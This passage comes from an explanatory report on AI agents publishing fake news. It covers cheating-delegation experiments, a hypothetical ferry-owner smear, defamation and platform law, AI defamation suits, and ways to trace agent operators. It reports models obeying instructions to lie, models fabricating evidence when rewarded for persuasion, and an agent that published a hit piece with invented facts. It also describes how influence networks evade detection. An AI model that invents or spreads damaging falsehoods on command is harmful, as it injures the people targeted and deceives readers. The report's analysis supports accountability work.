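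People cheated less when they had to put their request into words. In another study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report the rolls, and about a quarter asked for cheating. They weren't clearly more likely to ask this of the model. In a version about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants did ask models to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for people.

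When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied in about 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while the models complied in about 95% of cases in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more often. A general reminder about honesty did little to stop three of the four in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the participant's message, but an operator who wants lies is unlikely to add one.

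If people respond to requests for fake news in the same way, a human writer may well refuse a client's request to invent a witness. When the client uses an agent, there is no human writer to refuse the request or describe it later.

Not every experiment found this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated to agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The paper also describes older work by Hamman and colleagues, in which people who chose someone to give away money for them tended to pick whoever gave least, so people can delegate selfishness without AI. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.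 A ferry owner could do the same by hiring the marketing firm with the most impressive results without asking about its methods.

### Three orders

Suppose the ferry owner gives the agent one of three orders, and any of the three would lead it to publish the same interview with an engineer who doesn't exist.

| | "Publish this lie" | "Make my rival unpopular" | "Get me an audience" |
|---|---|---|---|
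| What the client intended | That readers believe a particular false story | That readers turn against the rival | That many people follow the page |
| What the client foresaw, or should have | The false story | That the agent might invent or distort things | That the agent would publish whatever spreads |
| What the client ignored | Nothing that matters | How the agent would do the damage | What the page said and whom it hurt |
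| Could the agent obey honestly? | No | Yes, if the rival has real faults | Yes |

When a client tells an agent to publish a particular lie, there is no responsibility gap. The client chose the falsehood and meant people to believe it, so the agent is no more to blame than a printing press.

A vague goal protects the client most when the instruction is "Make my rival unpopular". The client can say that the agent was supposed to report real breakdowns, and this might be true, since a ferry company may have plenty of real faults. In the die game, by contrast, the only way to earn more was to cheat, so turning the dial towards profit was close to asking for false reports. A client who knows of no real faults, or who has already seen the agent run out of true stories, is in nearly the same position as the participants in that game. The client should also expect some invention, given how much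 evidence Wei and colleagues' models fabricated when they were rewarded for changing someone's belief. Intending the damage without caring how it happens seems too close to lying to be a mere oversight.

The order "Get me an audience" involves no wish to hurt anyone. The evidence that a popularity goal leads an agent to make things up is also weaker, since only three of El and Zou's eight trained models made up more figures. A client who gives this order and checks the page now and then may deserve little blame for the first false story. The client deserves more blame for carrying on after finding out, as the MJ Rathbun operator did.

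A vague order also protects dishonest clients, because honest clients send the same order. Suppose 100 clients each tell an agent to make a rival unpopular. Forty of them would welcome an invented story, and the other 60 would be appalled by one. All the orders are worded the same, so an outsider who reads one has no reason to think it more than 40% likely that the client wanted lies.

A client's response to learning that a story is false is better evidence of what that client wanted. Suppose the agent invents a story and every client finds out. If 36 of the 40 clients who wanted lies keep the campaign running, and only 6 of the 60 who didn't do the same, then 36 of the 42 who continue wanted lies, or about 86%. The ferry owner avoided this test by looking only at a weekly chart of follower numbers. That may have been a busy person's habit or a precaution, but the owner could have opened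 the page at any time.

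## Which laws reach the client, the operator, the developer and the platform?

The law reaches the client and the operator most easily. Much fake news is legal, but anyone who publishes a false story that damages a named person or company, or pays somebody to publish it, can be liable for defamation in the United States and in Europe, even if a program wrote the story. Courts haven't settled when the developer is liable as well. Platforms have broad protection in the United States, but in the European Union they risk liability if they know about illegal material and leave it up.

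### What the rival would have to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out five things that a claimant needs to show in Delaware:

1. The statement is defamatory.
2. It reached somebody other than the claimant.
3. It refers to the claimant.
4. That other person understood it as defamatory.
5. It caused injury.

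The ferry agent's interview with the invented engineer probably meets all five, especially if the rival loses its licence. But the rival also has to prove that the publisher was at fault, which is harder when the writer is a program. In the United States, a private person or company usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, whether or not it acted out of spite. According to Adams, if the publisher is an organisation, the claimant has to prove this about the individuals responsible for the publication.

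The ferry firm had no human writer who knew the engineer was invented, and nobody there read the article. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, because it has no intentions. A public figure could therefore have a weaker case against a firm that doesn't read its articles than against one that does.

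American courts have partly closed this loophole. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate a story doesn't prove actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can. So it could matter whether the ferry owner looked only at the weekly chart out of habit or to avoid the truth. If the court treated the rival as a private company, negligence would be enough, and a firm that lets a program publish accusations unread would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

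The EU has no common defamation law, so the rules differ by country. In Germany, a claimant must prove fault to get damages, but not to get an order against repeating a false statement. The agent's lack of a state of mind therefore matters much less when the claimant only wants the story removed.

### Fake news that breaks no law

Dark Clark's forged recording about water cuts in La Paz shows a limit of defamation law. If a similar rumour spread in an American city, no resident could sue, because it would damage no particular person's reputation. The government couldn't simply ban it either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood alone as grounds for punishment, so a prosecutor needs something more, such as fraud.

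Since 2018, French judges have been able to order measures, in the three months before a national or European election, against misleading claims that could distort the vote. The claims must spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. These conditions fit an AI agent well, but the law doesn't apply outside those three months or to other elections.

The ferry agent's story about the 41 cancelled sailings is harder to challenge legally because every sentence in it is true. Some American courts accept that true statements can defame by implication, but many of them also require evidence that the publisher intended the implication, so it again matters what anyone at the firm had in mind.

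The rival might do better with advertising law, which covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The American Lanham Act lets a company sue over misleading claims in commercial advertising without proving that the advertiser meant to deceive. Under the EU's 2006 directive on misleading advertising, courts can order an advertiser to stop even if nobody proves intention or negligence. The rival would still have to prove that the local newspaper was really the owner's advertising.

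### Judging the people by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts deal with agents that lack intentions by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts would also ask whether the people who designed, ran or used the program behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with a program.

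They suggest two standards for people who publish what a model writes. If someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it's true, the law should count that as actual malice. Other users should take reasonable steps to check the output, because anyone who asks a model for damaging material should know that the model may make things up. The order to damage the rival's reputation comes close to actual malice, while an order to win followers doesn't, but the firm would still have a duty to check.

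The checks wouldn't have to be expensive. American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose again that each article has a 1% chance of containing a damaging invention, which makes three inventions a year if the agent publishes 300 articles. If one invention in 100 costs the rival €2 million, the expected harm is

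3 × 0.01 × €2,000,000 = €60,000

Checking 300 articles for three minutes each takes 15 hours, which costs €600 at €40 an hour. The checks would be worth making even if they caught only one fabrication in 50.

The main objection is that an objective standard would weaken the protection that actual malice gives free speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. That is true, but the publishers who use them have that liberty and do censor themselves. A small newspaper that carelessly missed an error in a model's draft about the mayor could be liable, while a newspaper with an equally careless human reporter would not be. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, adds that a model can't reliably tell public officials from private people, so a developer who feared negligence claims might restrict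 what it says about both. The post also argues that negligence liability has much in its favor. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* remains a proposal.

### Treating the program as somebody's agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks to agency law for rules about software. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, principals are liable for wrongs that they authorised or later ratified, and for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent.

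These rules already cover the ferry owner and the marketing firm, because the firm is made up of people. The rival could argue that the owner's order authorised the smear, or that the owner ratified it by continuing the campaign after finding out. Authority depends on what the firm could reasonably infer from the order, so a vague instruction wouldn't automatically protect the owner.

Applying agency law to the firm and its program would be riskier. Kolt quotes a warning that principals are less likely to be liable when their agents are more autonomous, so operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. A firm that approved every article would be liable for the interview, but it could avoid this by approving nothing and saying that the agent had acted on its own. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the ferry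 case, the firm could have prevented the harm most easily, but the owner may have more money to pay for it.

Agency law also limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits such unpredictable programs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise recommends using agency law as a list of harms to avoid, not as rules to apply directly. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), these proposals rely heavily on common law and leave out other legal systems, including those of most EU countries.

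Other scholars think courts already have the tools they need. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, Gervais and Nay point out that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to companies, which, like AI agents, have no minds.

### California's ban on one excuse

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would cover the ferry agent's operator and developer, and perhaps the owner as the agent's user.

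According to GovBuddy's *AB 316*, the marketing firm couldn't tell a Californian jury that the AI did it by itself. It could still use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. It could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen an invented engineer, which in a negligence case is nearly the same as saying the AI did it by itself.

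The law also doesn't create new liability, so a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. If the firm says nobody knew the story was false, it is denying that the claimant has proved the case, so the ban on the autonomy defence probably doesn't help the claimant.

In August 2026, Techdirt reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It added that the hard part is working out which person. Delaware officials, by contrast, are considering a new kind of company that would give legal personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026).

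### The chatbot cases

The best-known suits against developers concern false answers from their own chatbots and search tools. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. The table gives the latest known stage of five of these suits and one German case.

| Case | What the AI claimed | Status |
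|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the January 6 riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general had sued a solar company | In federal court, with a request to return it to state court |
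| Keene v. Google | An author had murdered three women | Part of the case survived in September 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran scams and subscription traps | Temporary injunction, with an appeal planned |

In Walters, ChatGPT wrongly named Walters as the accused when a journalist asked it about a lawsuit. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives the Georgia court's two main reasons for siding with OpenAI. First, OpenAI warned users that answers might be wrong, so a reasonable reader wouldn't take this one as fact. Second, the company hadn't been negligent, since its expert testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors. Neither reason would help the ferry firm, because its page looks like a newspaper and carries no warning, and the firm did nothing to reduce errors.

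Robby Starbuck's case against Google relies on a different kind of warning. He says he told Google about false claims several times, and that its legal department received letters in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Adams let the case continue because it was possible that the responsible people at Google had read the letters and done nothing. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, not probable.

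Starbuck also offered the AI's own output as evidence. He says it included admissions that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a program he accused of constant lying. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory is probably weak, since language models readily generate made-up exact figures and their output is not a reliable guide to their makers' motives. Google's own records could confirm or disprove the claims.

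Wolf River Electric may find it easier to prove its loss. PPC Land reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the Minnesota attorney general, though no government had sued it. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists the company's July 2025 request to return the case to state court as still pending.

Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges that the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. His actual offence involved marijuana, and he served 17 months in prison for it, World Journal reports.

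The Munich court disagreed with the Georgia court about warnings. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the court held that the AI overview was Google's own statement, partly because none of the linked sources connected the two publishers with the scams. The ruling isn't final, and Google will appeal, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

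*Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* noted that, as of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

### The developer behind a fake newspaper

The companies in these cases gave the false answers themselves, but the developer in the ferry case only supplied a model, and somebody else published the article. The rival would probably have to argue that the developer designed the model negligently. Ayres and Balkin would give developers a duty to test models, filter out harmful material and guard against foreseeable misuse, with each company's duty depending on its part in building the system. If the firm had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the developer could blame the firm for that.

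A warning letter would strengthen the case against the developer. Volokh argues in his post on the Munich ruling that a company could be liable for a knowing falsehood if it learns that its software regularly repeats a specific false claim and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could respond by closing the firm's account, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

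American developers may also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Volokh argues that a model that assembles a false accusation word by word is at least partly responsible for it, so the law doesn't protect the model's developer. He adds that protecting developers could leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* finds it less clear who the provider is, since the user didn't write the text, the developer didn't choose it and the model isn't a legal person. Google's motion against Starbuck didn't rely on Section 230.

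The marketing firm could try the same defence, because Section 230 also protects users. It would have to claim that the model's maker provided the interview and that the firm merely passed it on. That seems unlikely to work for a firm that set the goal and gave the agent a newspaper to publish in.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue software makers, but not over fake news. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover purely economic losses, such as the rival's lost licence. The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault easier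 to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The platform

Section 230 clearly protects the platform that hosts the ferry page, because the firm provided the articles. American courts have generally applied it even when the platform knew about the false story. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, reports that platforms recently won a case over the racist mass shooting of 2022.

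The protection is weaker when the platform's own AI writes something. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares two suits against Facebook. In one, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Facebook's AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads, though the suit later failed because of federal securities law. In the other, which was about how the algorithms amplified material, the court accepted the defence. So a platform could be at risk if its advertising tool rewrote the fire-alarm story, but probably not if its algorithms only showed the story to more people.

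Claimants have also tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a Californian judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, because the harm came from the design regardless of the content. The ferry rival couldn't easily make that argument, since its complaint is about what the article claimed.

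Platforms may have to spend more on defending themselves. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises a ruling that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to give it Section 230 protection. A platform that would eventually win may now have to go through a long case first.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform isn't liable for what users post until it knows that the material is illegal, and then it has to act quickly. The rival could send a notice identifying the interview and explaining why it is defamatory. A true but misleading story about cancellations would be harder to report, because the platform would have to decide whether it was illegal.

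The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, also have to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, even from legal material. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It would have to show that the platform had handled the overall risk badly, but wouldn't have to prove that any one story was false.

### Manipulation and disclosure under the EU's AI Act

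The AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers both suppliers and users of a system, so it could reach the ferry firm as well as a developer. A regulator would have to prove that

1. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. it was meant to distort people's behaviour, or did so, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
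3. they made a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made, and
4. this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

If the regulator can prove the effect, it doesn't have to prove intent, so the agent's state of mind doesn't matter. But the effect is hard to prove. In the persuasion trials, Hackenburg and colleagues needed thousands of participants and a control group to measure changes of a few points, and a regulator would have neither for a page that had already closed. The ferry case might be easier if a member of the licensing board testified that the interview had changed their vote.

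The disclosure duties look easier to enforce. Under the Act's timetable, from 2 August 2026 a professional user who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to say that it is AI-generated. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The ferry firm had no reviewer, so it would have to label its storm warnings as well as the interview. Developers have to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. A firm that invents a newspaper is unlikely to label it honestly, but a regulator could fine it for the missing label without proving that a story was false.

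Mako (2026), in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*, argues that these laws miss the main threat because they deal with platforms and individual pieces of content, and the AI Act doesn't treat coordinated activity by agents as a separate category. The criticism is fair of the AI Act. But the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services when they assess risks, which describes a network of agents fairly well.

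A separate category might also be hard to use. A rule against autonomous coordination would require a regulator to prove that agents, not people, ran the accounts, and Meta and the American officials disagreed on that point in the Iranian case. Rules about missing labels or fake identities can apply no matter who wrote the posts. Mako's point about resources is stronger, because the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which coordinates warnings between EU countries, lacks both the technical capacity and the mandate for sustained testing of such systems.

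### Suing over the MJ Rathbun post

If Scott Shambaugh sued in California over the MJ Rathbun post, he would first need the operator's name. The insults in the post would probably count as opinion, so his claim would depend on the made-up facts. If the court treated him as a private person, he could argue that the operator was negligent to give the agent a blog, tell it not to back down and read nothing it published. AB 316 would prevent the operator from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the operator could still argue that nobody had seen an agent do this before.

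The six days after the post would strengthen his case, because Adams notes that refusing to acknowledge a known or suspected error can be evidence of actual malice. However, the operator may have known only that readers were angry, not that the facts were wrong.

His chances against the other parties would be poor. There was no client, the companies behind the models didn't publish the post, and Section 230 would probably protect the service that hosted it. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use of AI, so it might not cover a hobbyist's "social experiment".

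### An order to influence an election

The law applies differently to the Israeli network that Meta removed. A candidate it criticised before France's 2026 municipal elections could sue over a specific false accusation, but not over its general stories about "Islamization". France's fast procedure against false claims doesn't cover municipal elections.

An EU regulation on political advertising, in force since October 2025, fits better. Paid political messages must carry a label naming the sponsor, and in the three months before an election, including a local one, firms may not sell political advertising to most sponsors from outside the EU. The regulation can apply to both client and firm, whether a person or an agent wrote the comments. But the authorities have to prove that someone paid for the comments, and Meta hasn't named the clients.

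Prosecutors could apply the American ban on foreign election spending to the bots in the New York mayoral campaign, because it covers local as well as national elections. But courts have limited the ban to messages that openly support or oppose a candidate. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that the people responsible knew they were breaking the law. Prosecutors worked around such limits in the 2018 indictment of the Internet Research Agency, which charged the defendants with bank and wire fraud, identity theft and defrauding the government, not with publishing false stories.

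Even a strong case achieves little if the defendants stay abroad. The EU imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog in July 2023, which froze any assets they had in the EU, but Meta was still finding Russian campaigns linked to both in 2026.

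## Can the people behind an agent be found?

Investigators can often find the accounts that an agent runs, and sometimes the people who run the agent, but they rarely find out who ordered the work. Some researchers want to make tracing easier by tying agents to registered people. That would help against careless operators, but a firm that sells fake news has good reason not to register.

### From the accounts to the client

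In the ferry case, an investigator would have to show that the fake newspaper and the accounts that praise it belong together, that the marketing firm runs them, and that the ferry owner ordered the campaign. Different people hold the evidence for each link.

| Link | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to each other | Identical posts within seconds, shared devices or internet addresses, the same ad images | The platform, though outsiders can see some of it |
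| Accounts to an operator | Sign-in addresses, phone numbers, ad payments, website registrations, requests to a language model | The platform, payment companies and the model's developer |
| Operator to client | Contracts, bank transfers, private messages, a witness | The client, the operator and their banks |

Behaviour is most useful for making the first link. For example, the network run from France and Spain used the same ad images at the same time as other known Russian operations, which connected it to them but did not identify anyone.

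Operators try to break the second link. Meta describes an Iranian network that used only American and Canadian internet addresses, and another that kept separate staff and devices for each of its brands. A Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived. Meta still traced all of these networks to individuals or to a country, partly because a platform has sign-in and payment records that outside researchers don't. That also makes its conclusions hard for outsiders to check.

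Investigators usually can't identify the client. In August 2026 Meta described nine networks besides the campaigns it tied to the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, and it didn't name a client for any of the nine. The owner orders from the marketing firm by phone or email and pays by bank transfer, so neither the order nor the payment passes through the platform. An influence-for-hire firm also uses the same methods for all its customers, so those methods lead investigators to the firm rather than the client. Freelancers may not know who the client is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* mentions Russian operations that used unwitting freelance social media managers.

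Even a bank record might not be enough. If the ferry owner paid the marketing firm €3,000 a month, the record would prove the owner was a customer, but the firm could say the money was for brochures. An investigator would need the messages or a witness, and usually a court order to get them.

### Does detection still work?

Meta concluded in August 2026 that behavioural detection remains effective against influence operations that use AI. It cites the networks it removed, which it found through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. The reasoning is sensible, since a better-written comment doesn't hide that 50 accounts share a device.

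But Meta can only count the networks it catches. Suppose 20 careless networks and 10 careful ones are active, and behavioural detection finds 18 of the careless ones and one of the careful ones. Meta can truthfully report that it caught 19 networks by their behaviour, but it could report the same number if there were 100 careful networks and it had still caught only one.

At least one of Meta's own cases also began with outside evidence: it found the network behind the International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information with it. Detection speed varies too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network that began targeting English speakers in summer 2025 and lost its accounts by the end of the year, before it had built a real audience. By contrast, the Iranian network aimed at Americans had tens of thousands of followers by the time Meta removed it.

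Two investigators who worked separately could estimate how many networks both had missed. Suppose Meta finds 20 networks and another group finds 15, of which 10 are also on Meta's list. Meta has then found two thirds of the other group's networks. If it finds two thirds of all networks, there are about 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Two companies could estimate how many influence operations exist by searching separately and counting how many appear on both lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would probably be too low, because a network that hides well from one investigator tends to hide well from the other. The companies would also have to keep their lists separate until they compared them, whereas at the moment they sensibly warn each other.

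### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have had mixed results identifying AI accounts one at a time. Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, gave a language model the profile, activity figures and recent tweets of each of 585 Twitter accounts and asked whether the account was a bot. The model was right 58% of the time. A system that divided the evidence between several specialised agents was right 70% of the time and found 83% of the bots.

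These results are weaker than they look. The published scores imply that 421 of the 585 accounts were bots, so a program that answered "bot" every time would have been right 72% of the time. They also imply that the better system wrongly labelled roughly 100 of the 164 real people as bots. The accounts came from a 2022 collection that predates ChatGPT, so the test gives little evidence about accounts that run on language models. However, the single model did particularly badly on accounts that consistently played a role, something language models do well.

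Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows for certain which real posts an AI wrote. To address this, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models impersonate real social media users and trained detectors on the resulting pairs of human and AI messages. They report high accuracy on real-world posts unlike those in the training data, where existing detectors often fail.

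*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* also partly disagrees with Meta. According to the paper, detectors that rely on account details and follower networks don't work against sophisticated AI bots, so the text itself may be a better clue. Both could be right, because Meta can examine devices, phone numbers and payments, while university researchers mostly work with public account information.

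Knowing that an AI wrote a post doesn't show that anyone is deceiving people, because many people use chatbots to tidy up their writing, especially in a second language. False alarms are also a serious problem on a large platform. Suppose agents run 10,000 of its 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of accounts run by people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 49,500 people, so about 85% of those flagged would be people. Platforms therefore have good reason to look for groups of accounts that act together, though this helps less with the ferry page, which could do its damage with a single account.

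### What open-weight models take away

The Dark Clark investigation depended on OpenAI's records of what the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own machines, OpenAI would have had no records to read and no accounts to ban, and couldn't have warned anyone else.

Knowing which model an operator used does little to identify the operator. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), agents that run on the same release of a model share the same model hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. Even if an investigator proved that the ferry page ran on a particular open-weight model, anyone who had downloaded that model could still be behind the page.

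Operators who use open-weight models still leave evidence with the platform. Their agents need accounts, phone numbers and an internet connection, and the operators may also pay for ads or rent a server. IntelEye used a Chinese model, yet Meta's automatic systems removed most of its accounts. Using a commercial model therefore adds less risk for operators whom the platform is likely to catch anyway, and more for those whose internal paperwork would give them away.

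Commercial models can also leave investigators with only part of the evidence, as when the MJ Rathbun operator switched between several companies' models.

### What Shambaugh could establish

Scott Shambaugh investigated the MJ Rathbun agent without any private records. Robert Lehmann showed him how to collect the agent's public activity from GitHub, as he explains in the forensics post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published its attack on him eight hours after this activity began.

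People have to sleep, so this is good evidence that software was running the account. It doesn't show who decided on the attack, because somebody could have typed an instruction in the seventh hour and then gone to sleep. Shambaugh also looked at when the agent was most active, which can reveal a person's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when Americans were awake.

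*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* notes that the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor, while the agent's posts used plain apostrophes and read like typical AI text. These differences suggest that a person wrote the statement. The operator also published it on the agent's blog, which shows control of the blog but doesn't prove that the operator told the truth about the agent's instructions.

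Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A court could have ordered GitHub and the model companies to hand over sign-in and payment records. Without such an order, he had a detailed record of what the agent did but didn't know whom to sue.

### Registering agents

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a victim needs a reliable path from a harmful act to a definite legal person. Watching an anonymous agent closely, or giving it a bad reputation, doesn't provide one. Someone has to connect the act to an agent, and then the agent to that person.

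In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues propose identity binding, which would check who a person or company is and link them to an agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. They also propose giving each running copy of an agent its own ID, so that an investigator could connect acts on different sites, or the work of several sub-agents, to the agent that started them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that makes it available).

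An intermediary could keep the name of the person behind an agent private and reveal it only when someone had a good legal reason. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure.

China has built a national system of this kind, which was due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. He and colleagues, whose authors work for organisations involved in it, describe how it works:

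1. A person proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The service confirms this to the State Information Center, a separate government body, with a reference code in place of the name.
3. The Center links the code to the agent's digital key.
4. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it proves that it has a registered owner, and the service keeps a record.
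5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority makes the Center hand over the code, and then makes the ministry turn the code into a name.

Neither body alone can identify the owner, and the services the agent uses never learn the owner's name, so they can't leak or sell it. However, a government with power over both bodies can identify any owner. He and colleagues admit that no technical barrier prevents this, and that the owner wouldn't receive a notification. Someone harmed by an agent can't look up its owner and has to persuade the authorities to act.

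China may soon require agents to be registered. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), the country's standards body published seven guidance documents on agents in June 2026 and plans to make those on identity codes mandatory after trials.

A mandatory code would still be easy to get around with a paid stand-in. The ferry marketing firm could give a student €100 to register the agent, and the system would trace the fire-alarm interview to the student rather than the firm. He and colleagues expect this, because every real-name registration system has created a black market in verified accounts. They also acknowledge that the system can't trace acts that bypass its records, so an agent that posted through an ordinary account on a foreign platform would leave only the usual evidence.

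Outside China, much less exists to identify the people behind an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Hadfield and Koh, who observe that identity and registration systems for agents are missing. They describe two ways to hold someone accountable: tie each agent to a responsible human, or make it a legal person with its own assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that tying agents to humans won't be enough, because agents will pursue goals in ways their owners can't predict. That may be a problem for future agents, but the owner's name alone would help the ferry rival.

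### Proving whom an agent works for

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose that agents carry proof of who sent them and what they may do. They would extend the systems that already let people sign in to one site with an account from another. The agent would present three digital tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent and one listing the permissions the user gave it. A newspaper's website could then accept an agent with permission to submit letters but reject one that tried to publish an article.

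This also works for agents that people run on their own machines. The main drawbacks are extra sign-ins and a loss of privacy, since the company that confirms the user's identity could track the agent from site to site. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating work to an agent.

Payments are further ahead. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists systems from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe that let agents buy things on a user's behalf. Shops and customers have a reason to adopt these systems because both want proof that a purchase is genuine. But the ferry firm wants readers to think that its page has human reporters, so its agent would sign in as a person, without a token. A platform would have to hinder agents without tokens, which requires recognising them first.

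### Marking what AI makes

A developer can mark AI output by attaching a record of its origin (metadata) or hiding a pattern in the content itself (a watermark). The mark would help readers tell whether an AI made a picture, and some operators will forget to remove it. Marking would also support the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act.

Marking AI-generated content is a poor way to find the people behind an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that watermarks are meant to show that content came from an AI, not which system produced it. Chan and colleagues add that people can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks, and that putting the user's identity in a mark would raise privacy problems. An operator with an open-weight model could often switch the marking off. South and colleagues conclude that watermarks and records of origin are not enough to hold anyone accountable for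 an agent.

### Checking customers and proving there is a person

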